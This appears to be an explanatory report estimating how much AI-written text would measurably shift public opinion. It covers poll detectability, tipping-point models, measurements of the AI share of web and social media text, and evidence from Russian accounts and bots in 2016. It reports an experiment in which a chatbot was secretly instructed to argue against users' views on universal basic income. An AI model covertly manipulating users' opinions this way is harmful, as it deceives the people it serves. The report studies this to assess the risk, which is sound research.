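# How Much AI-Generated Text Would Measurably Shift Public Opinion

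## What would count as a measurable shift in public opinion

AI-generated text is text that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has written wholly or mostly, regardless of who publishes it. It can be a news article, a product page, a political comment or a reply on social media. Such text costs very little to produce, and many people worry that enough of it could change what a whole population believes. The forecasting question is what share of public discussion AI would have to write before surveys could detect a shift in collective opinion, meaning the average or the distribution of views in a population.

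No study has directly measured what share of text AI would have to generate to shift public opinion, and no single number would answer the question. AI could write 90% of all published text without changing opinion if few people read it, if it argued every side, or if human authors would have written much the same thing. A far smaller share might have a large effect if it reached most voters and all argued for the same side. When a shift becomes measurable also depends on the survey's sample size. A poll of 40,000 people would detect a slow drift well before a poll of 1,000 would.

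### Exposure and direction

Text can change people's opinions only if they read it, so the share of production differs from the share of exposure. The share of production is the fraction of all published text that is AI-generated. The share of exposure is the fraction of what people see that is AI-generated, and it can be much lower. *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, found that AI had written only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google Search in June 2025, although more AI articles than human ones were by then appearing on the web.

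Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that differences in exposure far outweigh differences in persuasiveness. A widely seen message often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as a typical one, but hardly any message is tens of times as persuasive as the average. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people to keep consuming little political news however much AI produces. This is one reason they expect lasting, large-scale changes in opinion to remain difficult to achieve.

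Even people who control a chatbot can find it hard to expose users to a particular argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid American registered voters to use a chatbot that the researchers had built. For one randomly chosen group, they instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (UBI, a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The researchers expected nearly everyone in that group to encounter the argument at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and some suggested conversation topics to the platform, but by the end of the eight weeks 40% of the group had still not encountered the argument.

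The effect also depends on which side the AI-generated text supports. Suppose that 30% of what people read about a ballot measure is AI-generated, with two thirds of it in favour and one third against. If the two sides are equally persuasive, the opposing text cancels half of the supporting text, leaving a surplus of supporting text equal to 10% of what people read. With an even split, average opinion might not move at all, though the two camps could drift further apart. Researchers would detect that only by comparing the spread of survey answers as well as the mean. Much AI-generated text, such as recipes, takes no political position, so it raises the AI-generated share of what people read without pushing political opinion either way.

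### Persuasion effects and their units

A persuasion effect is the average difference in opinion between people who received a message and a comparison group that did not. Researchers often measure opinion on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement) and report the effect in points.

An effect of 5 scale points is a change in average opinion, not the percentage of people who changed sides. If half of a population starts at 20 and half at 80, a message that moves everyone up by 5 raises the average from 50 to 55 without moving anyone across the midpoint. If a message instead moves one person in ten from 25 to 75 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average also rises by 5 points, but 10% of the population has changed sides.

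Average shifts in opinion tend to combine different individual reactions. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, give a made-up but plausible example on a scale from 1 to 5. Two thirds of people hold strong views and do not change them. Of the remaining third, half do not react, 40% move one point towards the message and 10% move one point away. The average effect is ⅓ × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.1 points, although about 13% of the population moves towards the message and 3% moves away.

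The UBI experiment shows how the same shift in opinion looks in different units. At the end, Velez and colleagues had a separate group hold a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI. It moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers scatter around their average). That was 0.49 points on the study's five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100, since a five-point scale spans four units. When the researchers recoded one question as a yes/no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the same conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or roughly 1 point out of 100 and 1 percentage point.

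Those figures count movement towards whichever side the chatbot argued, and it argued against what each person already thought. The average in a poll would have moved much less, because supporters and opponents shifted in opposite directions. The open conversation lowered support for UBI by 0.42 standard deviations among people who had favoured it and raised it by 0.22 among those who had opposed it. In a population with equal numbers of each, average support would have fallen by only 0.10.

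Economists often use a different measure, the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow set out in 2010. It is the difference in outcome between two groups, divided by their difference in exposure and then by the share of people who did not already agree. If a campaign reaches 60% of one town and nobody in a similar town, half the residents agreed beforehand, and support ends 3 points higher in the first town, the rate is 3 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5) = 10%. This means the campaign persuaded one in ten of the people it reached who did not already agree. The rate depends on the estimate of exposure. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric and its effect on donations, reports a rate of 0.94% assuming the rhetoric could have reached everyone in a county, and about 9.45% assuming it could have reached a tenth of them.

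### What a pair of polls can detect

Pollsters question only a sample of people, so their results differ from the true value by chance. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that a margin of plus or minus 3 percentage points means the result would fall within 3 points of the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the survey. A simple random sample of 1,067 people has that margin. News reports often overlook that a comparison between two polls includes the error of both. In Pew's example, a candidate's lead grows from 5 points to 8, but the margin of error on that 3-point change is plus or minus 8 points.

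The detectable shift is the smallest change in collective opinion that a given survey design would reliably pick up. By convention, "reliably" means with 80% power, so if a shift of that size is real, four out of five pairs of polls would show a statistically significant difference. The calculation starts from the standard error of the difference, which is the typical gap that chance alone produces between two polls. It equals the standard deviation times √(2/n), where n is the number of people in each poll. With a standard deviation of 30 scale points and 1,000 people per poll, the standard error is 30 × √(2/1,000), or about 1.34 points.

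The detectable shift is 2.8 times the standard error, a multiplier that Gelman and colleagues also use when they check the plan for a drug trial. It is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true shift were exactly that large, chance would leave half of the observed differences below the threshold. If the true shift were 0.84 standard errors larger, four fifths of them would exceed it. With a standard error of 1.34 scale points, two polls of 1,000 people can therefore detect a shift of 2.8 × 1.34, or about 3.8 points.

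For a yes/no question with opinion near 50%, the standard deviation is about 50 percentage points, and the smallest shift the same two polls can detect is about 6.3 percentage points. Halving the detectable shift requires polling four times as many people.

| People in each of two polls | Detectable shift, 0–100 scale (standard deviation 30) | Detectable shift, yes/no question near 50% |
|---|---|---|
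| 1,000 | 3.8 scale points | 6.3 percentage points |
| 4,000 | 1.9 scale points | 3.1 percentage points |
| 14,000 | 1.0 scale point | 1.7 percentage points |
| 39,000 | 0.6 scale points | 1.0 percentage point |

Detecting an effect the size of the one eight weeks of stealth persuasion produced would take two polls of roughly 14,000 people, even if the persuasion pushed everyone the same way.

Actual polls are somewhat less sensitive than the table shows. Pollsters weight answers so that the sample matches the population, which increases the random error. Statisticians call this increase a design effect. With a design effect of 1.5, a poll of 1,000 people is as precise as a simple random sample of 667, and the smallest detectable shift rises from 3.8 scale points to 4.6. A panel, which interviews the same people twice, can detect smaller shifts because much of the difference between people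 cancels out. If people's two answers correlate at 0.8, a panel of 1,000 can detect a shift of about 1.7 scale points.

Analysts can also pool many ordinary polls. Pew notes that gradual movement across a series of polls can be good evidence of a trend even when the difference between any two of them is not. Pooling does not correct errors that all the polls share, such as those caused by people whom no pollster reaches or by AI programs that answer online surveys in place of people.

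### Smooth change and tipping points

Suppose that opinion responds linearly to AI-generated text, moving 1 scale point for every 10 percentage points of exposure share. Two polls of 1,000 people each would detect the change once the share reached about 38%, and two polls of 14,000 would detect it at 10%. These thresholds depend on the size of the polls and don't mark any change in how opinion responds. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports a roughly linear response in simulations, where average opinion on abortion becomes steadily more favourable as a larger fraction of users let a language model edit their posts.

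A tipping point is a share above which a small further increase produces a large change in the group. The usual model comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who in 1978 described a crowd in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he or she joins in. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person starts unprompted, which is enough for the second, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would riot alone. The two crowds have almost the same average threshold, so a survey of average attitudes might give no warning of a cascade. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of abrupt change across several disciplines, notes that outcomes in this model can jump with no change in average preferences.

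*Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) adds a seed to the model, a fraction s of the population that is active from the start whatever others do. In a large population, the final active fraction, a, satisfies a = s + (1 − s)F(a), where F(a) is the fraction of the remaining people whose threshold is a or lower. If most thresholds lie in the middle of the range, with F(a) = 3a² − 2a³, the critical seed, above which activity spreads to everyone, is one ninth. A seed of 10% ends with about 17% of people active, a seed of one ninth (11.1%) with 25%, and a seed of 12% with everyone.

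However, the jump depends on how the thresholds are distributed. If high thresholds are more common than low ones, so that F(a) = a², a seed of 10% grows to 11% of the population, a seed of 20% grows to 25%, and a seed of 50% grows to 100%. The final share rises with the seed without a sudden jump.

Smooth changes and tipping points are easy to confuse in real data. A researcher who tracks a smooth change with small polls will find no significant effect until the change is large enough to detect, and its sudden appearance will look like a tipping point. Larger polls would distinguish the two, because they would detect a smooth change at a lower level of exposure but leave a true tipping point where it was. The difference also affects whether the change can be reversed. Under the straight-line assumption, halving the exposure halves the effect, but in Granovetter's model people who have joined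 do not leave, so removing the seed afterwards does not reverse the change.

How well the model fits opinion is debatable. *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks* (2013) lists voting and public opinion among its applications, but the model describes a yes-or-no act that depends on how many others have already acted, whereas people give their views in surveys privately. The model seems to fit best when people keep a view to themselves until enough others have voiced it. Bots, which are automated accounts posing as people, could then be the first to voice it.

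### What caused the change

If two very large polls taken a year apart showed support for UBI rising by 5 percentage points while the AI-generated share of what people read doubled, they would establish that opinion moved, but not why. The AI-generated text may have caused the shift, but unemployment may also have risen that year, or a popular politician may have taken up the idea.

Comparing people within one survey poses a similar difficulty. *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Christoffersen, 2026) surveyed about 1,000 American adults during the 2024 presidential election and about as many after it. Both times, those who reported seeing more campaign material they suspected was synthetic had less confidence in the election. The material may have lowered their confidence, but it is at least as plausible that people who already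 distrusted elections were quicker to suspect what they saw.

A randomly assigned comparison group deals with both problems. In the UBI experiment, every group lived through the same news between August and late September 2026, so a final difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues could also check the method by comparing two groups that had used the same unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. Before the final conversation, the two groups' views differed by a negligible 0.009 standard deviations.

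Sampling error also limits which shifts can be measured. On the yes/no question, the stealth estimate of 1 percentage point had a standard error of 1.36, so the comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 3.8 points or more. Effects that build up over time are even harder to detect. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of respondents to detect the accumulated effect of several doses of partisan media.

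The comparison group also determines what an experiment measures. A group that reads nothing shows the effect of AI-generated text compared with no text. If a campaign would otherwise have paid people to write the same leaflets, the comparison group should read the human version, and the effect of using AI may be close to zero even if the leaflets change opinions. An experiment that samples scattered individuals cannot reproduce a cascade, because most of their friends and neighbours are not in the experiment. To see a tipping point, researchers would have to assign whole communities to more or less AI-generated text, and each community would count as little more than a single observation.

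## How much public text is already written by AI

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that by mid-2025, AI had written or helped write roughly 35% of newly published English-language websites. The share was about zero before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Their sample came from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves copies of web pages. For each of 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025, they aimed for 10,000 web addresses, took at most one page per site and retrieved its earliest saved copy. They kept the longest paragraph on each page and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. Because of the one-page rule, a small business's website counts as much as a national newspaper's. The 35% is therefore a share of new websites, and is a poor measure of how much text they hold or how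 many people read them.

Dolezal and colleagues classified the paragraphs with Pangram v3, a commercial detector that sorts text into AI-generated, AI-assisted and human-written. It made no mistakes on their test texts of more than 50 words, but they used only 20 AI texts and 20 human texts in each length range. A detector that wrongly flags 14% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of classifying all 20 correctly. Pages older than ChatGPT provide a much better check, since hardly any of them can contain AI text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues ran a later version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two.

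### Six feared harms

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common fears about AI text. They asked American adults whether they shared each fear, with about 300 people answering each question. They then checked whether a measure of each feared harm rose and fell with the AI share in the monthly samples.

| Fear about the spread of AI text | Adults who agreed | Correlation with the AI share | Statistically significant |
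|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and viewpoints grow more alike | 61% | 0.47 | Yes |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | 72% | 0.56 | Yes |
| False statements become more common | 75% | −0.19 | No |
| Articles link less to outside sources | 70% | −0.12 | No |
| Texts grow longer and say less | 61% | −0.02 | No |
| Individual styles give way to one voice | 83% | 0.24 | No |

(The published answers about false statements add up to 110%, so the 75% may be wrong.) People who rarely used AI were more likely than regular users to have these fears.

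The correlations alone are weak evidence, because the AI share rose through most of the period and would correlate with anything else that rose. Comparing the pages directly is more convincing. Pages with AI text were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written pages were, and their average score for positive tone was about twice as high.

The study gives no reason to think that AI made the web less accurate, but it could easily have missed a moderate decline. Fifty paid fact-checkers each examined claims from five articles, which makes at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month. With 33 monthly points, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant.

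For collective opinion, the growing similarity probably matters most, since similar texts are less likely to offset one another. However, the similarity measure mostly reflects a page's topic. For example, two pages advertising roof repairs would score as very similar but wouldn't change anyone's views on immigration.

### How detectors err

Detectors infer from a text's style whether AI wrote it. Some, like Pangram, are trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing, while others, like Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Both flag some human text by mistake and miss some AI text, so the share of texts they flag can differ from the share AI wrote.

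If AI wrote a fraction p of the texts, and a detector catches a fraction s of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the human ones, the fraction flagged will be ps + (1 − p)f, so p = (fraction flagged − f) ÷ (s − f). Visokay and colleagues built a more elaborate version of this correction for 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web. They had set the free version of Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of real English pages from before 2022. It flagged 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, apparently because site templates caused errors. It also caught only 72% of the AI text in one English test collection and 36% in other languages.

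After correcting for these errors, they estimate that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. For English-only pages, the estimate was 33%. The estimate for all pages depends somewhat on how much the detectors' accuracy has changed since 2022. It rose to 27.7% when they assumed no change, but that version of the model fitted the data much worse.

### Old pages and mixed text

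*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the same archive with the same free detector but reported a far lower number, finding signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026. Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Visokay and colleagues included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, and estimate that without this rule the detector would have flagged 13 to 19% of English pages. They also added an allowance for AI text that the detector missed.

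A page's age also matters, because most older pages predate ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on more than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, similar to the 35% for new websites. Pew Research Center, which published the study, says that only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random selection.

Mixed text is harder to classify. The free detector scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and Pew counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. A page that a person wrote and a chatbot polished can reach that score. When Pew ran Pangram's commercial model on 62,370 of the pages, it classified 4% of them differently from the free version, which is a large share relative to the headline figure of 10%.

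Visokay and colleagues tested AI detectors on essays and scientific texts with known shares of AI writing. Pangram's models flagged a quarter or more of the documents in which AI had written less than a quarter of the text, while Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents in which AI had written more than three quarters. What counts as "AI text" therefore depends partly on the detector used.

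The estimated share of LinkedIn posts written by AI depends heavily on which detector classes are counted. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored almost a million posts from June 2025 to February 2026 with the same free detector, which has four classes running from human-written to AI-generated. It put 23% of the posts in the AI-generated class. Counting every post outside the human-written class would raise the AI share to 85%, but by that standard 58% of posts from 2012 to 2022 would also count as partly AI.

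The strict count is usually more useful for forecasting opinion, because a person who has a chatbot tidy up an argument would have made that argument anyway, unless the editing changes what the post says.

### Social media, news and fact-checked claims

The 23% figure for LinkedIn also needs correcting, because the detector classified 6.6% of the older posts as AI-generated. The formula above gives a true share of about 18% if the detector catches all AI text, and about 25% if it catches 72%. Wu and colleagues also cite another 2026 estimate of more than 40% for long LinkedIn posts.

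Figures for other platforms are older and vary widely. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, report earlier estimates that AI wrote about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024, and roughly 40% of contributions on Medium and Quora. Detectors need a few dozen words, so Wu and colleagues excluded posts of fewer than 50 words. Short replies and comments, where much political argument takes place, remain poorly measured.

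Estimates for news depend on what counts as an article. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), a later study by Graphite, sampled English web articles of at least 100 words, including listicles, regardless of readership, and found that AI had written nearly half. An audit by Russell and colleagues, summarised by Visokay and colleagues, checked 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. It detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local outlets.

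Graphite's estimate of the AI share of new articles has stayed about level since early 2025, while the AI share of all pages in Common Crawl has been rising by about 8 percentage points a year. Both findings can be true because, if half of new articles come from AI, the AI share of all pages keeps rising as new articles are added to older human-written pages.

The measured share is much lower among social media texts that repeat fact-checked claims, but the data are out of date. *Beyond speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors flagged 0.93% of such texts from 2021 and 1.85% of those from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. In a separate set of X posts about the American election, the flagged share rose from 0.44% to 2.39% during 2024.

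When AI text is this rare, wrong flags can outnumber correct ones. On a test collection of social media posts, the detectors caught half of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the human ones. If AI wrote 200 of 10,000 posts, the detectors would catch about 100 of them and wrongly flag about 106 human posts, so more than half of the flags would be mistakes. Macko and colleagues argue that at least 1.7% of the 2023 texts were AI-generated or AI-modified, because at least 93% of their detectors' flags were correct on test collections. But AI had written at least half of the texts in those collections, and the share of flags that are correct falls as AI text becomes rarer. The doubling between 2021 and 2023 is more informative than the level in either year.

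### From what is published to what people read

AI text can make up a high share of what is published but a low share of what people read, because a few sites get much of the attention and AI text is less common on them. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by PageRank, a link-based score that can be read as the share of time someone clicking links at random would spend on a site. The top group, about 900 sites including Wikimedia and the Financial Times, held 4% of pages but received 30% of this visitor's time. AI text appeared on 11.6% of the group's pages in August 2026. The bottom group held 38% of pages and received 21% of the visitor's time, and AI text appeared on 27.5% of its pages.

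Visokay and colleagues do not report an exposure-weighted average, but their numbers allow a rough estimate. AI prevalence rises steadily from the top group to the bottom, so the groups in between fall between 13% and 27.5%. Weighting each group by the time visitors spend on it gives an AI share of about 16 to 21%, compared with 23.6% when every page counts equally.

That reduction is modest compared with the one in Google's results, where Graphite found an AI share of 14%, against about half among new articles. Readers find pages through search engines and recommendation feeds far more often than by following random links, so ranking can reduce the AI share of what they see well below what the link structure implies.

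Wu and colleagues found that an author's LinkedIn posts got slightly more reactions and comments when AI had done more of the writing. A rise of 0.1 in the detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1, went with 1.5% more engagement, mainly because those posts were longer and contained fewer links. Engagement isn't the same as views, and authors may use AI on the posts they care about most. Still, these data show no sign that LinkedIn's readers skip AI posts, so the discount for search results may not apply to social media.

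All of these figures are proxies for exposure. To measure it directly, researchers would have to record the pages and posts that a representative group of people opened and run a detector on them. They would need the distribution as well as the average, because a small minority may see most of the AI text, just as a small minority saw most of the posts from Russian accounts in 2016.

### Much text, little common direction

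Most of today's AI text does not seem to push a single opinion. Dolezal and colleagues attribute its spread largely to economic incentives rather than coordination. They did not measure motives, but their explanation fits where the growth occurred. According to Visokay and colleagues, the least-linked 99% of sites account for about 79% of the increase since 2021. These sites mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals.

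The LinkedIn data support the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues compared the fifth of authors who used AI most with the fifth who used it least. Politics was the subject of 1.6% of the heavy users' posts and 5.9% of the light users'. The heavy users posted more often, so they wrote well over half of the two groups' posts, but only about a quarter of the political ones. AI's share of text about a political issue may therefore be much lower than its share of all text, at least on a professional network.

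Today's saturation shows that AI can write a third of new websites while mostly advertising services and filling company blogs.

Prevalence studies do not show that AI text has left opinion unchanged, because they estimate how much text AI wrote without recording which side it takes. AI text can lean one way without any coordination, since millions of people rely on the same few chatbots and a slight slant in a chatbot would appear in everything it writes. If AI wrote 30% of what people read about an issue, and 55% of that text favoured one side while 45% favoured the other, the first side's surplus would equal 3% of everything people read about the issue.

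## Russian accounts and Twitter bots in the votes of 2016

Researchers have looked for effects of one-sided text on collective opinion in two votes of 2016, the American presidential election and the British referendum on leaving the European Union (Brexit). Language models played no part in either vote. Employees of the Internet Research Agency, an organisation in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian government, posed as Americans on social media. This was an influence operation, an organised and usually covert attempt to change what a public believes or does. Bots, most with unknown owners, also posted for both sides in both votes.

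The two best-known studies reach opposite conclusions. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, found no meaningful relationship between seeing Russian posts and changing one's opinions or vote. Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2018), in *Social Media, Sentiment and Public Opinions*, calculated that bots could account for 1.76 percentage points of the vote for Brexit and 3.23 points of the American vote. The evidence for the null result is much better, although it doesn't rule out effects large enough to matter in a close election. The bot estimates assume that a correlation between tweets and votes is causal.

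### How many Russian posts people saw

The polling company YouGov interviewed 1,496 American Twitter users in three waves between April and October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The respondents also shared their Twitter account names. Eady and colleagues collected every post that the accounts they followed had made in the eight months before the election, 1.2 billion in all, and looked for posts from accounts that Twitter had since linked to foreign governments. They could not tell who had read a post, so they counted it as an exposure if it could have appeared in the respondent's feed.

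In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Russian accounts supplied roughly 3% of the posts from these three sources, but a far smaller share of the whole feed. Over the eight months, the feeds contained 786,634 posts from foreign influence operations, 86% of them Russian. Russian posts made up about 0.06% of the 1.2 billion posts.

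Even these averages overstate what a typical user saw, because 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure and 10% for 98%. That 1% is only 15 people, who would each have had about 140 Russian posts a day in their feeds. The least exposed 90% would have had about ten each over eight months. In the final month, the median respondent had none. Exposure to ordinary political content was less concentrated. The top 1% accounted for 24% of the exposure to posts from news media and 37% to posts from politicians.

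Headline figures about the operation's reach don't show how much exposure varied between users. Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million American Twitter users could have seen at least one Russian post, but that total includes both people who could have seen a single post in eight months and people who could have seen thousands.

Concentrated exposure limits how far a campaign can directly move public opinion. If Russian posts had moved the most exposed tenth of Twitter users by 10 points on an opinion scale and nobody else, the average among Twitter users would have moved by 1 point. About a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so the national average would have moved by about 0.2 points, far too little for ordinary polls to detect.

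The most exposed people were also poor targets for persuasion. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, and most of them probably favoured Donald Trump already. Few respondents followed a Russian account. Most exposure came through retweets by ordinary users they followed, and by election day retweets accounted for 75 to 80% of it.

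Exposure was as concentrated among the Russian accounts as among their audience, with 1% of the accounts producing 89% of the posts that reached respondents' feeds. More accounts like the other 99% would have added very little exposure, which is a reason to doubt that cheap text alone would make such an operation much more effective.

### The estimated effect on votes and opinions

Eady and colleagues compared each person's preference between Trump and Hillary Clinton in April with their vote in November, and checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had shifted more. They then used the fitted model to predict how the respondents would have voted without any Russian posts. The predicted Trump vote was 0.18 percentage points lower without the posts, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher.

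They did the same for opinions on eight campaign issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, which respondents rated from 0 to 100. They also tested whether exposed people had come to see the two candidates as further apart. The estimated relationships were about 0.05 standard deviations for issue positions and 0.06 for perceived polarisation. About 6% of the estimates were statistically significant, roughly what chance would produce, and none of those indicated greater polarisation.

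A small or noisy study can miss a large effect. Equivalence testing deals with this by making a large effect, rather than no effect, the hypothesis to reject. The researcher chooses a bound, say 2 percentage points, and tests the hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large, once for each direction. If the data reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the effect is smaller than 2 points in either direction.

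This means checking whether the 90% interval fits inside the bounds. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail. The interval for the Trump vote fits inside bounds of plus or minus 2 points, so the data rule out effects that large. It does not fit inside plus or minus 1 point, because its lower end is −1.15.

### What the null result leaves open

The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.59 percentage points. Multiplying that by 2.8, as for a pair of polls, gives about 1.6 points, the smallest effect the study could reliably have detected.

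Effects well below that could matter in a close election. Eady and colleagues compare the upper end of their range, a rise of 0.78 points in the Trump vote, with his lead of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they call his narrowest win. His lead in Michigan was narrower, at about 0.2 points. Each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the gap between them by two votes, so a rise of 0.78 points from such switches would add about 1.6 points to his lead. But the estimate applies only to Twitter users. If they were a fifth of voters in every state, his lead would grow by about 0.3 points. That would have been enough to decide Michigan but not Wisconsin or Pennsylvania, and Trump would have won the presidency without Michigan. These calculations use the extreme end of the range, and the central estimate is a slight fall in the Trump vote.

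The limits on changes in opinion are looser. For 17 of 18 outcomes, equivalence tests ruled out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That limit is about six times the effect of the eight weeks of stealth chatbot persuasion described earlier. It is also 20 times the effect in a large field experiment that Eady and colleagues cite, in which targeted advertisements moved opinions on issues by about 0.01 standard deviations. If answers had a standard deviation of 30 scale points, 0.2 standard deviations would be 6 points, which is more than the 3.8-point shift that two polls of 1,000 people can detect.

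Exposure to the Russian posts was not random, so the estimates could also be biased in either direction. People who followed accounts that shared partisan material may have been moving towards Trump anyway, which would make the posts look more effective than they were. But strong Republicans had most of the exposure, and people who already preferred Trump in April could not switch to him, which would push the estimate down. An alternative model that adjusted for each person's preference in April gave much the same result, which makes this second problem less worrying.

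The study also began after the Internet Research Agency started targeting Americans in English, in about 2014, so the April answers would already include any effect of the agency's earlier posts.

This evidence is of limited use for forecasting the effect of AI-generated text, mainly because the exposure share was small. If opinion moves 1 scale point for every 10 percentage points of exposure share, as assumed earlier, a 3% share would move it by 0.3 points. Detecting that shift would take two polls of about 157,000 people each. A null result is therefore expected at this share, even if a 30% share would have a clear effect.

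### People who interacted with Russian accounts

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, had reached a similar conclusion from data on a later period. They used two surveys, from October and November 2017, of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter gave them the identities of the Russian accounts, so they could see which respondents had interacted with one between the surveys, for example by liking its tweets or following it.

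They measured six outcomes:

- feelings towards the other party;
- willingness to work or socialise with its members, or have one marry into the family;
- position on a scale from liberal to conservative;
- answers to ten political statements;
- the number of political accounts the person followed;
- the share of those accounts that leaned towards the person's own party.

None of the six measures changed significantly among people who had interacted with Russian accounts. But the main comparison was between only 44 such people and 1,106 others. With groups of those sizes, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.43 standard deviations or more. Accounting for people's earlier answers would lower this threshold to about 0.27 if earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8. A single open conversation with a chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations in the UBI experiment,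 and a few tweets would presumably move it much less. The results did not change when Bail and colleagues used broader definitions that put more people in the exposed group.

Some people in the comparison group had probably seen Russian posts too. Twitter had deleted retweets of the Russian accounts along with the original tweets, so Bail and colleagues could not count people who had seen Russian posts because a friend retweeted them. They thought this gap was unlikely to matter because retweets were much rarer than mentions in their data. In the 2016 feeds, however, people saw Russian posts mainly through retweets. If the same was true in 2017, some of the 1,106 had also seen Russian posts, which would reduce any measured difference between the two groups.

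In the study, the strongest predictor of interacting with the accounts was following mostly political accounts on one's own side, and the next was a high interest in politics. As in 2016, the operation mainly reached people whose views were already firm.

### From bot tweets to votes

Gorodnichenko and colleagues studied bots of any origin. They collected tweets about the two votes and kept those whose hashtags clearly supported one side, about 2.7 million on the referendum and 7.2 million on the American election. They flagged an account on any day it met at least one of four conditions. For the British data, these were posting an unusually large number of tweets (the threshold was 10), posting at least five tweets between midnight and 6 a.m., posting the same text at least three times, and being a newly created account with a high average volume. They counted an account as a bot if they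 flagged it on more than half of its days.

A very active human campaigner could also meet these conditions. One published example of a bot had existed since 2010 and sent about 45 tweets a day, including retweets of jokes and of a remark about the price of school holidays. Still, the classification matched that of a standard detection tool for 90% of accounts. About 0.2% of the accounts were bots by this definition, and they produced roughly a tenth of the tweets.

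The estimate of 1.76 points for Brexit comes from three steps:

1. **Measure how people reacted to bots.** Gorodnichenko and colleagues counted tweets in ten-minute intervals and estimated how many human tweets followed each bot tweet, allowing for the time of day and for earlier activity. One extra bot tweet for Leave led to about two extra tweets from human Leave supporters. For Remain, the figure was about 0.7. People hardly reacted to bots on the other side, and most reactions were over within a few hours.
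2. **Remove the bots.** They used the fitted model to calculate how people would have tweeted without the surges in bot activity. On the day before the referendum, 62.76% of human tweets supported Leave. Without bots, the model puts the share at 60.69%, which is 2.07 points lower.
3. **Convert tweets into votes.** Across the regions of the United Kingdom, each additional percentage point of pro-Leave tweets went with 0.85 points more of the vote for Leave. Multiplying 2.07 by 0.85 gives 1.76.

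The same steps for the American election imply that bots lowered Trump's vote share by 3.23 percentage points. On the day before the vote, 48.42% of human tweets supported Trump, and the model estimates that the share would have been 53.89% without bots. Multiplying the difference of 5.47 points by a slope of 0.59 gives 3.23. Gorodnichenko and colleagues point out that the bots "helped" Clinton, whose supporters' tweets surged shortly before election day.

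The estimated effect in Britain would not have changed the result either. Leave won 51.9% of the vote, and subtracting 1.76 points gives 50.1%, still a majority. Gorodnichenko and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the bots could have affected the outcome. The estimate is uncertain enough that this would be possible if the method were sound.

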